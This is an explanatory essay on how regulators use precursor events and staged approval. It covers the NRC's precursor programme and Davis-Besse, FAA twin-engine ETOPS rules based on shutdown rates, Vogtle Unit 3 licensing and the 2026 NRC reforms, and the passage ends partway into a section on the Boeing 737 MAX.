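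The programme aimed to finish each analysis within 4 to 12 months. Unusual events could take longer because analysts had to develop new methods for them (Reyes 2004, *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*). For Davis-Besse, researchers had to study the corroded metal in a laboratory and model how likely the lining was to burst. By contrast, analysts took less than two months to produce a preliminary score for a loss of outside power at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, because they had scored many similar events before.

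The hole was obviously dangerous, and the NRC acted without waiting for the analysts' score. Within two weeks of the discovery it asked other plants with similar reactors about the condition of their heads, and in 2003 its inspection programme gave Davis-Besse a "red" finding, the most serious colour. The NRC let the plant restart in March 2004, with a replacement head, six months before the analysts sent out their preliminary score for review.

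The delay did more harm to the statistics, because a few severe events make up most of the measured risk, and until a score is final, an analyst studying trends has to leave the event out or guess its size. The programme had run later than this before. Sattison notes that it skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up with more recent ones, and did not finish analysing them until 1997. Even a prompt score might not have raised an agency-wide alarm. The performance target that Reyes (2004) describes allowed one significant precursor a year, so the NRC could have met its goal in a year when a reactor head had a hole in it. The agency was already planning to lower the limit to zero for fiscal 2005.

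### Two failures with different remedies

The 1977 event was a near miss as well as a precursor. Alarms went off, steam tore insulation from a steam generator, and within weeks engineers knew almost to the second what the operators had done. But there was no reliable way to turn that knowledge into instructions for other crews. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the NRC's new office were sensible remedies.

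The corrosion was a precursor without a near miss. No pump failed and no alarm sounded, so there was no event to report. A count of precursors taken in 2001 would have missed the hole in the reactor vessel head, although it was one of the most dangerous conditions at any American reactor in decades. Better reporting could have helped a little if somebody had connected the clogged filters, the dirty coolers and the rust-coloured deposits, but only an inspection of the bare metal could have confirmed the corrosion.

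Inspections like this are hard to defend in advance because they cost money, expose workers to radiation and usually find nothing. In 2003 the NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor heads, which it had previously left to each plant's judgement. The rule was tested at Davis-Besse in 2010, when inspectors found that the nozzles on the replacement head were cracking too, after about six years of use, and that some had begun to leak. This time they found the cracks before the acid had seriously damaged the steel. The company repaired the nozzles and installed another new head the following year.

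## Twin-engine flights over oceans: permission widened with engine reliability

Engine failures in flight are easier to study than the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which produced no countable events. A large fleet has several a year, and they rarely hurt anyone, because an airliner with two engines can fly to an airport on one. But each is a precursor to losing both engines. For four decades, regulators have used the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns to decide how far from an airport a twin-engine airliner may fly.

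### From 60 minutes to beyond 180

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the American rule to 1936, when an airline had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along its route. In 1953 the limit became 60 minutes' flying time from an adequate airport, in still air at the aircraft's speed with one engine stopped. It applied over both land and sea. A twin-engine aircraft could cross the North Atlantic only by staying near the airports of Canada, Greenland and Iceland.

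| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1953 | 60 minutes for airliners with two or three engines |
| 1964 | Three-engine airliners exempt |
| 1977 | 75 minutes for some twins in the Caribbean |
| 1985 | 120 minutes |
| 1988 | 180 minutes |
| 2000 | 207 minutes in the North Pacific, when the usual diversion airports are unavailable |
| 2007 | Beyond 180 minutes in certain regions, in some of them without a fixed limit |

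The 60-minute rule dated from the era of piston engines, and jet engines were much more reliable. By the 1980s some new twins could match the payload and range of many older aircraft with three or four engines, but ALPA, the American airline pilots' union, recalls that the airlines, the FAA and the union were all wary of letting twins fly farther from airports. The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) set the first general limit at 120 minutes and required at least half of any extended stretch of a route to lie within 90 minutes of an airport. The FAA said it would not consider longer diversions until experience with these flights clearly justified them. The first twin it approved under the new guidelines was the Boeing 767-200ER, according to *Extended Range Operation of Twin-Engine Commercial Airplanes* (1985).

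These flights became known as ETOPS, now short for "extended operations." Their number grew worldwide from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, according to the FAA (2007).

### One approval for the design, another for the airline

The FAA first approves a particular combination of airplane and engine. Among other requirements, the airplane must have at least three independent sources of electrical power and cargo fire suppression that lasts 15 minutes longer than the longest permitted diversion. The approved flight manual must state that this approval does not authorise any airline to make the flights.

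Each airline then applies separately, because poor maintenance can ruin a reliable engine. Under the FAA's system from 1988, an airline normally needed 12 months' experience with the airplane and engine before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another 12 months at 120 minutes before it could go to 180. According to Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018), an airline needs 24 months' experience, at least 12 of them at 240 minutes, to fly a twin beyond 240 minutes.

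The FAA can shorten the earlier waits for an airline that shows it is ready in other ways, but the airline must still make a validation flight. Under the 1985 guidelines, FAA staff watched the crew handle emergencies such as one engine losing all thrust, unless they had already seen this in a simulation.

### Why shutdowns are worth counting

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the current design standard, sets these main conditions for a manufacturer that relies on service experience:

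- The world fleet of that airplane and engine has accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours. The FAA may accept fewer if other evidence makes up for them.
- The fleet's in-flight shutdown rate, averaged over the latest 12 months, is no higher than 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes, or 0.01 beyond 180 minutes.
- The manufacturer has investigated the shutdowns and found effective remedies, with some exceptions.
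- A test flight has shown that the crew can safely complete a diversion with one engine stopped and other serious faults.

A fleet with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can qualify for 120 minutes only if the manufacturer lists changes that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

A hundred twin-engine airplanes flying ten hours a day accumulate 250,000 engine-hours in about four months, but only 125,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, flying those hours without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about one per 42,000 flight hours, which would be a terrible record for an airliner. Engine shutdowns are frequent enough to provide more information over the same period.

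Suppose the fleet flies all 250,000 hours within the 12 months, and the number of shutdowns follows a Poisson distribution. The last column shows how often a fleet with twice the permitted shutdown rate would pass by luck.

| Longest diversion | Limit per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns expected at the limit | Chance that a fleet twice as bad passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 | 0.3% |
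| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | 7% |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 | 12% |

Counting engine shutdowns is a good test for 120-minute diversions but a weaker one for longer diversions. More reliable engines shut down less often, so measuring their shutdown rate takes more flying. The FAA acknowledged in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) that rates are typically "not very stable" until a fleet has flown 1 or 2 million engine-hours. At 2 million hours, a fleet whose true shutdown rate was twice the strictest limit would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

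For a young fleet, the FAA therefore recommended focusing on individual events. Five shutdowns are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if three of them came from the same cracked pipe, engineers know what to redesign. The FAA worked this way from the start. Its 1985 guidelines called for 250,000 engine-hours before an assessment but set no fixed shutdown rate. Specialists looked for the cause of each problem and required a remedy.

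The FAA added numerical reliability targets in 1988. In 1990, after airlines complained that they had no say in modifications to approved fleets, it stopped routinely ordering new ones. From then on it would demand changes only if a fleet missed its target or something else made it unsafe. This was fairer to the airlines, but a fleet that comfortably met its target could now keep a known fault that the FAA would previously have made its owners fix.

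### The chance of losing the second engine

The shutdown rate also gives an estimate of the danger itself. Let r be the shutdown rate per engine-hour, and consider a 10-hour flight. Either engine could stop first, at any point, so the probability of a first shutdown is about 2 × 10 × r. The other engine must then run for the length of the diversion, T hours, and the probability that it stops during that time is about r × T. If the two failures are independent, the probability of both is

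20 × T × r².

At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, r is 5×10⁻⁵. With a 2-hour diversion, the chance of a double failure is 1×10⁻⁷, or one flight in 10 million. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours and a 3-hour diversion, it is 2.4×10⁻⁸, or one in about 42 million. If 1,000 flights of this second kind took off every day, one double failure would be expected in roughly 115 years.

Both figures are upper bounds in one respect, because they assume that every shutdown happens at the farthest permitted point from an airport, when most happen closer. But they also assume that the second engine is no more likely to fail than usual, even though it has to work harder after the first shuts down. The FAA's 1985 guidelines allowed its analysts to raise the second engine's assumed failure rate where necessary.

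The same guidelines set a target of no more than 10⁻⁸ per hour for losing both engines to independent causes. Over 10 hours this is 10⁻⁷, which equals the bound for the 120-minute limit.

The FAA used a risk formula to justify twin-engine flights more than 180 minutes from a diversion airport. It multiplied the length of a route by the average distance to a diversion airport and by the square of the engine shutdown rate. Halving the shutdown rate from 0.02 to 0.01 would therefore cut the calculated risk to a quarter, so the route, the diversion distance or both could grow until their product was four times as large without raising the risk above its original level.

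European regulators preferred a limit that tightened from 0.014 for 3-hour diversions to 0.01 for 10-hour ones. The FAA chose 0.01 for all diversions beyond 180 minutes, so it would not have to reassess the engines each time a manufacturer asked for a longer diversion. The difference hardly matters under the simple formula, because even a 10-hour diversion at 0.01 gives 2×10⁻⁸, slightly less than the 180-minute bound.

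With engines this reliable, other dangers become more important. The FAA put the historical rate of fires in cargo and baggage compartments at about one per 10 million flight hours, about 40 times the calculated rate of double engine failure at the 180-minute limit. Extra engines don't help put out a fire, and they help little if the cabin loses pressure and the aircraft has to descend to 10,000 feet, where it burns more fuel. A Boeing study of a modern four-engine airliner on a 16-hour route found that if the cabin lost pressure between about 7¼ and 12½ hours into the flight, the aircraft could reach neither its destination nor its starting point. In 2007 the FAA therefore extended many of the rules to passenger airliners with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

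### When both engines fail for the same reason

The calculation says nothing about a single cause that stops both engines, and the FAA considers such causes a bigger threat to long flights than independent failures. Its examples include:

- An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all three engines because mechanics had installed a part incorrectly on each of them.
- A Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over Alaska, which severely damaged all four engines.
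- An Air Canada Boeing 767 took off with too little fuel in 1983 and glided to a landing at Gimli, in Manitoba.
- An Air Transat Airbus A330 leaked fuel over the Atlantic in 2001 without the crew realising how much they were losing. It landed in the Azores without power.

The last two aircraft were twins. The FAA called both safe landings "extremely lucky."

Even if shared causes were rare, they would account for most of the risk of losing both engines. Defense Daily considers the possibility that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that affects both engines. At a rate of 0.02, the chance of any shutdown on a 10-hour flight is 4×10⁻⁴, so the chance of losing both engines to a shared cause would be 4×10⁻⁷, about 17 times the figure for independent failures. Shortening the permitted diversion would not reduce this risk much, because an aircraft that has lost both engines can glide for only about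 half an hour.

The rules address each of these causes. Airlines must avoid having the same mechanic work on both engines during one maintenance visit, so that one misunderstanding does not affect both. Staff track oil consumption and engine condition, partly to avoid a cascading failure, in which a worn engine breaks down when the crew demands more power from it. Airlines must load enough fuel to divert at low altitude after a loss of cabin pressure. Since 2007 new designs have also needed an alarm that warns the crew of a fuel shortage while they can still reach a diversion airport, although the FAA exempted existing twins seeking approval for 180 minutes or less.

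These precautions are sensible, but no number comparable to the shutdown rate shows how well they work. The FAA based its list on past events, so a new kind of shared failure would not be on it.

The shutdown rate can also leave out warning signs. Defense Daily points out that crews sometimes leave a troubled engine running, which does not count as a shutdown. The FAA confirmed this in 2007, when it excluded engines that keep running but fail to produce the desired thrust. It does count as a shutdown if a pilot briefly switches an engine off and on again to clear a fault, even if the engine then runs normally for the rest of the flight. Manufacturers have to report losses of thrust separately, but a fleet could have many of them without exceeding its shutdown limit.

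### The Boeing 777: tests in place of experience

Waiting for 250,000 engine-hours to accumulate is expensive for an airline that has bought a long-range aircraft. Boeing wanted the 777 to be ready for 180-minute diversions on its first day in service, and the FAA agreed in 1995. United Airlines began flying it that June. European authorities allowed only 120 minutes at first and required airlines to operate at that level for a year before moving to 180.

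The FAA accepted tests and analysis in place of a service record, an approach it calls "early ETOPS." The current version, which the FAA based largely on the 777's special conditions, requires a manufacturer to do the following:

1. Review the failures that caused shutdowns or diversions on its earlier airplanes, and show how the new design prevents them.
2. Run a complete engine installation through a long ground test, then take it apart and inspect every piece.
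3. Fly the airplane on simulated airline routes, including diversions of the maximum length on one engine, using the maintenance procedures that airlines will use.
4. Report and resolve problems during development, and keep doing so for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours in service.

Supporters of this approach could argue that an airline's first year of flying is a haphazard test, because the aircraft might never have to make a long diversion in bad conditions, whereas a test crew can arrange one. During that year the airline also carries passengers on an engine whose reliability nobody has yet measured, even if it keeps them closer to an airport.

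The strongest objection is that flight tests are too short to establish a low shutdown rate statistically. A manufacturer would need 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown to show with 95% confidence that an engine's shutdown rate is below 0.02 per 1,000 hours, and no flight-test programme comes close to that. The FAA was therefore relying on Boeing's ability to find the causes of failure in advance, and tests are least likely to reveal causes that nobody has thought of or that take thousands of hours to develop.

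The record partly supported each side. No 777 is known to have crashed because its engines failed independently. By 2003, according to the FAA, the fleets approved for extended flights were consistently achieving 0.01 or better, half the limit for 180 minutes. But in 1997 British Airways temporarily took its 777s off transatlantic routes because bearings were wearing out in the gearboxes of their General Electric engines, a problem the tests had not revealed. The airline had already been flying the aircraft for more than a year, so the European waiting period might not have caught it either.

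The absence of a crash cannot settle the argument. Suppose the new engines had been unreliable, with a failure rate of 0.05, and airlines made 10,000 ten-hour flights in the first year. The formula gives 0.0015 expected double failures with 3-hour diversions and 0.001 with 2-hour ones, so the year would almost certainly have passed without a double failure under either policy.

In January 2008 a British Airways 777 from Beijing was about to land at Heathrow when ice in the fuel system restricted the flow to both engines. The aircraft came down short of the runway, and everyone survived. It was the first 777 that an airline lost in an accident. The model had been in service for over 12 years, so neither the American tests nor a year of flights under Europe's 120-minute limit had exposed the weakness. Both engines lost thrust but kept running, so under the FAA's definition the event would not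 have counted towards the fleet's shutdown rate.

### When the record worsens after approval

The manufacturers continue to calculate the world fleet's shutdown rate after approval, updating it each month to cover the latest 12 months of shutdowns and engine-hours. If the rate rises above the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it. It can then order modifications to the aircraft, shorten the permitted diversion or withdraw the approval.

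Airlines also monitor their own fleets, but a small airline's shutdown rate is a poor guide to how reliable its engines are. The FAA gives the example of ten twins that each fly ten hours a day, or 73,000 engine-hours a year. One shutdown raises this airline's rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the strictest limit, for 12 months. Even if its engines were exactly as reliable as the limit requires, the airline would be over the limit about half the time. A fleet ten times as large could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit.

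Airlines feared that they would lose their permission through bad luck, and the FAA promised not to revoke it solely because of a high engine shutdown rate. An airline must investigate every shutdown and report what it is doing to prevent another. The FAA will restrict the airline if the shutdowns have a common cause or result from a wider fault in how it runs these flights. This approach is reasonable for a small fleet, but it replaces an automatic limit with a judgement, and an airline has a strong incentive to argue that its latest shutdown was an isolated event.

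The best-known restriction came in April 2018, when the FAA cut the permitted diversion time for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140. Several engines had failed, and inspectors had found cracked blades in others. Rolls-Royce had also discovered that some compressor blades could vibrate at high thrust until they cracked. After one engine stops, the crew normally runs the other at high thrust for the whole diversion, so the first failure would make a second more likely.

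The FAA based this decision on how the blades failed, and did not need to show that the shutdown rate had crossed a limit. The rate would have been a poor measure of this danger because it comes almost entirely from flights on which both engines share the load. Suppose the fleet still met the limit of 0.01, but an engine left alone had a 1% chance of failing before the aircraft landed. The probability of losing both on a 10-hour flight would be 2×10⁻⁶, nearly 200 times what the formula gives for a 330-minute diversion.

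A 787 limited to 140 minutes could still cross the North Atlantic, but on some Pacific routes its airline had to fly a longer path or use a different aircraft.

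## Licensing a reactor: from construction permit to full power

The NRC requires most of the evidence before the operator loads any fuel, because once a reactor has run at power, its fuel is highly radioactive and needs cooling even after a shutdown. After loading the fuel, the operator raises the power in steps and tests the plant at each one. Airlines could start with less risk, by gathering engine-hours on short routes before they applied to fly longer ones.

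Vogtle Unit 3, near Waynesboro, Georgia, went through the whole sequence between 2009 and 2023. It was the first reactor to start up under a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. Most of the dates and figures below come from the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024).

### Approval on paper

Vogtle 3 is an AP1000, a standard Westinghouse design. The NRC reviewed the design, the site and the licence application separately, so a company that builds the same design elsewhere does not have to justify it again. These reviews can reveal a cooling system that is too small or a site that might flood, and correcting either is cheap before construction begins. A mistake at this stage exposes nobody to radiation, but if reviewers miss a design flaw, every plant of that design may have it.

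The NRC issued the licence in February 2012. It required the operator, Southern Nuclear, to complete 875 inspections, tests and analyses, each with a criterion for passing, before loading fuel. Amendments later merged or deleted more than half of them, leaving 398. The company did the work and reported the results. NRC staff reviewed every report but inspected only a sample of the work, and those inspections took more than 30,000 hours.

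Setting criteria in advance makes it harder for a company or a regulator under pressure to accept a poor result. In June 2022, according to the NRC, inspectors found that cables for four valves lacked the required one-inch separation. Without that separation, one fire or short circuit could disable equipment that is supposed to fail independently. The NRC rated the fault as having very low safety significance, but an inspector can find this kind of fault with a ruler, while it might go unnoticed for years in a running plant.

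The same strictness also wasted effort. One batch of coating for the containment building had a density of 99.88 pounds per cubic foot, just below the minimum of 100. The company had to write an analysis justifying the 0.12% shortfall, and the NRC had to review it.

Before loading fuel, the company also brought the reactor system to its working temperature and pressure, using heat from the pumps. These tests can reveal leaks, vibration and faulty valves while there is nothing radioactive in the reactor. They took 94 days at Unit 3 and 42 at its twin, Unit 4, according to Reuters Events' *Vogtle’s troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*. Unit 4's tests were probably shorter because crews had already solved many of the problems at Unit 3.

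Southern Nuclear reported on 29 July 2022 that Unit 3 had met all the criteria, and the NRC agreed five days later.

### From fuel loading to full power

The 103(g) finding was the last one the NRC had to make before Southern Nuclear could load fuel or begin the start-up sequence, according to Georgia Power's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022). An airline, by contrast, has to return to the FAA each time it wants to fly farther from an airport.

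Other checks could still stop the company between steps. Its test programme required staff to review the results at one power level before moving to the next. The licence also contained technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working in each state of the plant and what operators must do if any of it is not. NRC inspectors based at the site watched the tests.

| Stage at Vogtle 3 | What it can reveal | Heat from the core just after a shutdown |
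|---|---|---|
| Hot tests without fuel, 2021 | Leaks, vibration, faulty valves | None |
| Fuel loading, October 2022 | Damaged or misplaced fuel | Almost none |
| First criticality and low-power tests, from March 2023 | A core that does not respond to its controls as calculated | Up to about 10 megawatts |
| Power raised in steps, to May 2023 | Cooling, turbine and control systems that do not work together | Rising to about 200 megawatts |
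| Tests at full power, to July 2023 | Faults that appear only at full load | About 200 megawatts |

The figures in the last column are calculated for a reactor with a full output of 3,400 megawatts of heat and low-power tests limited to 5% of that. They are based on the rule that a reactor shut down after a long run still produces about 6% of its earlier power. The column shows why the order of the steps matters. When operators at Davis-Besse turned off the emergency cooling in 1977, they avoided serious consequences largely because their reactor was at 9% power. If a crew at a new plant misreads an instrument, the mistake is much less dangerous during the low-power tests than at full power.

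Unit 3 reached first criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself, on 6 March 2023 (Georgia Power, *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches initial criticality*, 2023). It began supplying the grid in April. The operators tested the reactor, its controls and the plant as a whole at each power level (World Nuclear News, *Vogtle 3 reaches full power*).

On 9 July, after the unit had reached full power, the reactor's emergency shutdown system activated automatically, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 09, 2023* (2023). Southern Nuclear's *Licensee Event Report 2023-005-00* (2023), apparently about the same event, gives the cause as inadequate logic for tripping the turbine. The design review, the 398 criteria and the first climb to full power had not revealed the fault. The unit entered commercial operation on 31 July.

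The tests had to be ordered so that, as the NRC put it, the safety of the plant never depended on untested equipment. The design called for certain tests only on the first AP1000, or the first three, and operators at the Sanmen and Haiyang plants in China had already done them. The NRC therefore excused Vogtle, in Georgia, from three tests, including one for vibration inside the reactor vessel. This was sensible as long as Vogtle's reactors matched the Chinese ones in every way that affected the results.

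### When the rules assume too much danger

In early 2023, after loading the fuel but before first criticality, crews at Unit 3 found leaks and vibrating pipes. The technical specifications would have required them to cool the plant down before making repairs, then repeat tests to return to the same point. The NRC had based those rules on the worst accident in a core that had been running at full power, but this core had never run and so had almost no heat to remove.

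The Breakthrough Institute's *What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Got Right at Vogtle 3* reports that the NRC took three days to approve a licence amendment needed to fix a pipe brace, when people had expected a month's wait costing $30 million. Staged permission works better when the restrictions also take effect in stages. For Unit 4, Southern Nuclear asked in advance for some of the specifications to take effect only at first criticality, and the NRC agreed.

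### Two routes to a licence

Under the older route, a company obtains a construction permit based on a preliminary design, completes the design as it builds, and then applies for an operating licence. The 92 power reactors operating in the United States in 2022 were all licensed this way, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation*.

This route suits an unfinished design, because engineers can use test results that arrive during construction. But the owner may spend billions of dollars on a plant before learning whether the NRC will let it run. It is also awkward for the NRC to refuse a license once the reactor is built. In 2001, NRC staff found it hard to make Davis-Besse shut down even a few weeks early, and a refusal would cost the owner far more.

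The combined licence moves the main decision to the beginning, when changing the design is cheap. At the end, the NRC only has to decide whether the company built what it promised and met the criteria. The weakness is that those criteria have to be written before the plant is built. No AP1000 was running anywhere in 2012, and by August 2023 the NRC had dealt with 195 requests to amend the licences of Vogtle's two new units.

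Early approval does not protect a big project from other risks. The NRC licensed two more AP1000s at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina in March 2012, but their owner stopped building them in 2017.

### Which changes need permission

The NRC sorts design information for the AP1000 into tiers. Tier 1 contains the principal features and the test criteria, and the owner needs an exemption to depart from it. Tier 2 contains the supporting detail, which the owner can change without asking the NRC unless the change also affects Tier 1, the technical specifications or a specially marked part of Tier 2 called Tier 2*.

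The owner must also check each Tier 2 change against safety criteria much like those for operating reactors. It must get the NRC's permission before making a change that would, for example, make a known accident more than minimally more likely or make a new kind of accident possible.

One change that needed approval concerned the accumulators, tanks that use gas pressure to push water into the core in an emergency. The licence required the company to test them with nitrogen. The plant's nitrogen system was not ready, so the company wanted to use compressed air, which would have worked just as well. It had to apply for both a licence amendment and an exemption because the criterion specified nitrogen. If it had instead wanted to buy a drain valve from a different manufacturer, and only Tier 2 specified the original one, it could have done the safety test itself, kept a record and fitted the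 valve.

So whether a change needs permission depends partly on where the detail is written down, as well as on how dangerous the change would be. In one case the company needed an amendment to edit a bibliography, because the whole document was Tier 2*. The NRC later let the company judge Tier 2* changes against set criteria.

The industry wants more freedom to make changes during construction. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Experience with Making Changes during Construction under Part 52* says that waiting for approval disrupted work and raised costs. The institute, which represents the industry, also told the NRC that builders should be able to change Tier 1 details at their own risk, since there is no radiological danger to the public before fuel loading. That is true, but a bad weld may be hidden behind concrete by the time the fuel arrives. The NRC already had a compromise that let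 a builder go ahead during the review if the NRC did not object, but the builder had to undo the work if the NRC eventually refused the change.

### The new rules for new designs

The AP1000 uses ordinary water as its coolant, and engineers have decades of experience with water-cooled reactors. Many companies now want to build reactors cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal, which have much less operating experience behind them. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and license reactors faster. Three NRC steps in 2026 affect what counts as evidence, and two of them carry out that order.

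In March the NRC approved Part 53, a voluntary alternative to the two existing routes. Congress had called for it in a 2019 law, long before the order. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that probabilistic risk assessment mostly supplements other requirements under the older rules but is central to Part 53. Applicants use it to decide which equipment matters most for safety and to plan for emergencies and security. The NRC expects the assessment to cover failures inside the plant, outside hazards such as earthquakes, accidents involving several reactor modules, and the risks of unfamiliar fuels and coolants. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets.

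This is more flexible than a list of required equipment written for water-cooled plants, much of which would make no sense for a helium-cooled reactor. But the assessment must include a failure probability for every important part, and nobody has decades of operating data on hundreds of molten-salt pumps, so engineers have to borrow figures from similar parts or use their judgement. Even the NRC's models of plants with long records have missed precursors. Part 53 also requires applicants to show that safety features work, through some combination of analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience.

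Part 53 may also change the order of the stages. A manufacturer can load fuel at the factory if the reactor has features that prevent a chain reaction during transport. Fuel loading would then come before the reactor arrived at the site, whereas at Vogtle it came after ten years of site work.

In October the NRC completed a rule on demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense). A company applying for a commercial licence may now use information from that authorisation to show that its design performs its safety functions. According to the NRC, the company must explain how the earlier work satisfies NRC regulations and address any differences in design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that the NRC followed the rule with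 voluntary guidance for applicants in November.

The strength of such evidence depends on what a company wants to prove. Suppose operators run a small reactor for two years and switch off its pumps several times. If the core stays cool each time, that is strong evidence that the design can cool itself without pumps. But two years without an accident show almost nothing about how often accidents happen. By the rule of three, they rule out only rates above 1.5 a year. Two years is also too short to show how the metal will have aged after 20, since even the corrosion at Davis-Besse took several years to become dangerous.

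The third step is still a proposal. In July the NRC published a 553-page package that would, among other changes, let owners depart from some Tier 1 descriptions without an exemption. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC cited Vogtle, where some of the requested Tier 1 changes may not have been important to safety. The package would also remove greater standardisation as a reason for the NRC to order changes to a certified design during construction.

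A more consequential part of the proposal would define the accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand, focusing on "credible, realistic risks." This could stop companies from spending money on accidents that cannot happen to their type of reactor, but a real risk could be wrongly judged not credible. Before 1999, many engineers would probably have doubted that one flood could disable several safety systems at Blayais. The proposal has a second category for less likely events, which would receive some attention, but less than those in the first. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said he expected the commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

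### Progress by late 2026

Several advanced reactor developers have returned to the older route of starting with a construction permit, which makes sense for designs that are still changing. Kairos Power and Abilene Christian University received permits for test and research reactors in 2024, according to POWER (2026). The NRC finished its review of TerraPower's construction permit application in 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled.

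The NRC has also permitted construction of the Long Mott plant in Texas, where four gas-cooled reactors are to make steam for a Dow chemical site. Kovaleski notes in *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* that this was the third permit for an advanced reactor in 2026. The review took 18 months. The owner still needs an operating licence before it can load fuel, a step the NRC authorised for Vogtle 3 in August 2022.

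Small military reactors may supply some of the demonstration data. In August 2026 the US Army's Janus programme awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate microreactors at Army bases, according to ExecutiveGov. Radiant is developing a one-megawatt reactor and plans a fuel facility in Tennessee. The Vanguard USA reports that the NRC completed the facility's environmental assessment in November but had not granted the licence, which would let Radiant receive and store fresh fuel but not put it in a reactor.

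### How fast should licensing be?

Nieh says that the NRC's regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs." The Heritage Foundation and two reactor developers, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, supported the October rule. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the rule's supporters called traditional licensing slow and expensive. Repeating a good test for the NRC after a federal department has already paid for it delays the plant and produces no new information.

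Vogtle only partly supports this case. The NRC concluded that it had caused no unnecessary delay there. It was judging itself, but it did usually approve amendments by the date the company had requested. Even so, the average review grew from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016, before managers set targets. A builder who must plan around an eight-month wait loses flexibility even if the answer comes on time. The Breakthrough Institute, which praised how quickly the NRC handled the pipe brace, attributed most of the cost of that delay to interest on the owners' loans. Jigar Shah, who ran the Energy Department's loan office, drew lessons from Vogtle that had little to do with licensing, such as finishing the design before starting construction and training enough workers.

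Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours new reactors, also wants a faster NRC. She points to TerraPower's 18-month review as evidence that the agency can speed up under its existing rules. But she insists the NRC must keep its independence and technical capacity, partly because foreign buyers of American reactors rely on its reputation.

Opponents of the October rule included the Union of Concerned Scientists, Oregon's energy department and New York's energy research authority. FedScoop reports that critics feared companies could bypass independent civilian oversight, because some military data might be classified and the departments may accept different levels of risk or different containment. The NRC replied that nothing in the rule allows it to "forego an independent review," and added a passage confirming that safety standards stay the same.

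The rule's text supports that reply, but the executive order weighs against it. Under the order, the NRC should consider only risks arising from the new commercial use and should not revisit those the other department has already addressed. A reviewer who thinks the Department of Energy tested too little can still object that the applicant has not met an NRC requirement. Whether reviewers will feel free to do so depends on the agency's management.

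They will also have less time. The order sets a limit of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and enforces it by restricting the fees the NRC can collect, so a slow review could cost the agency money. The agency is also losing staff. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks," and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs in fiscal 2027. The loss of experienced staff is the most serious of the objections, because judging thin evidence about an unfamiliar design takes more experience than checking a familiar one against a list.

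Outsiders will have less opportunity to catch safety problems that the NRC's staff miss. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a rule published on 3 November sets deadlines for hearings in which people challenge a licence, except hearings on starting up a reactor under a combined licence. Two weeks later the NRC narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who review reactor safety. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and will lose its power to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days.

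New reactor designs should still qualify as novel, so the committee may lose little of its influence over them. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed the change. Outside review can also fail, as it did when the committee did not pass on Michelson's warning before the Three Mile Island accident. The new limits take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

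## The Boeing 737 MAX: a certified aircraft whose risk had changed

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On both flights a single faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had made this software much more powerful late in development without updating its hazard assessment. After the first crash, FAA analysts predicted about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying.

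### A new aircraft on an old certificate

A type certificate is the regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. The 737's certificate dates from 1967, and the MAX was the 12th modified version. Boeing applied for the MAX's amended certificate in January 2012, according to the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General.

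The review of an amended certificate concentrates on what has changed. The changed parts, and any others that the change affects, should meet current rules, while the rest can usually stay under older ones. The FAA can also excuse a changed part if meeting the current rule would be impractical or add little safety. This exception allowed the MAX to keep an older type of crew warning system, although a completely new design would have needed one that helps pilots sort out several alarms at once.

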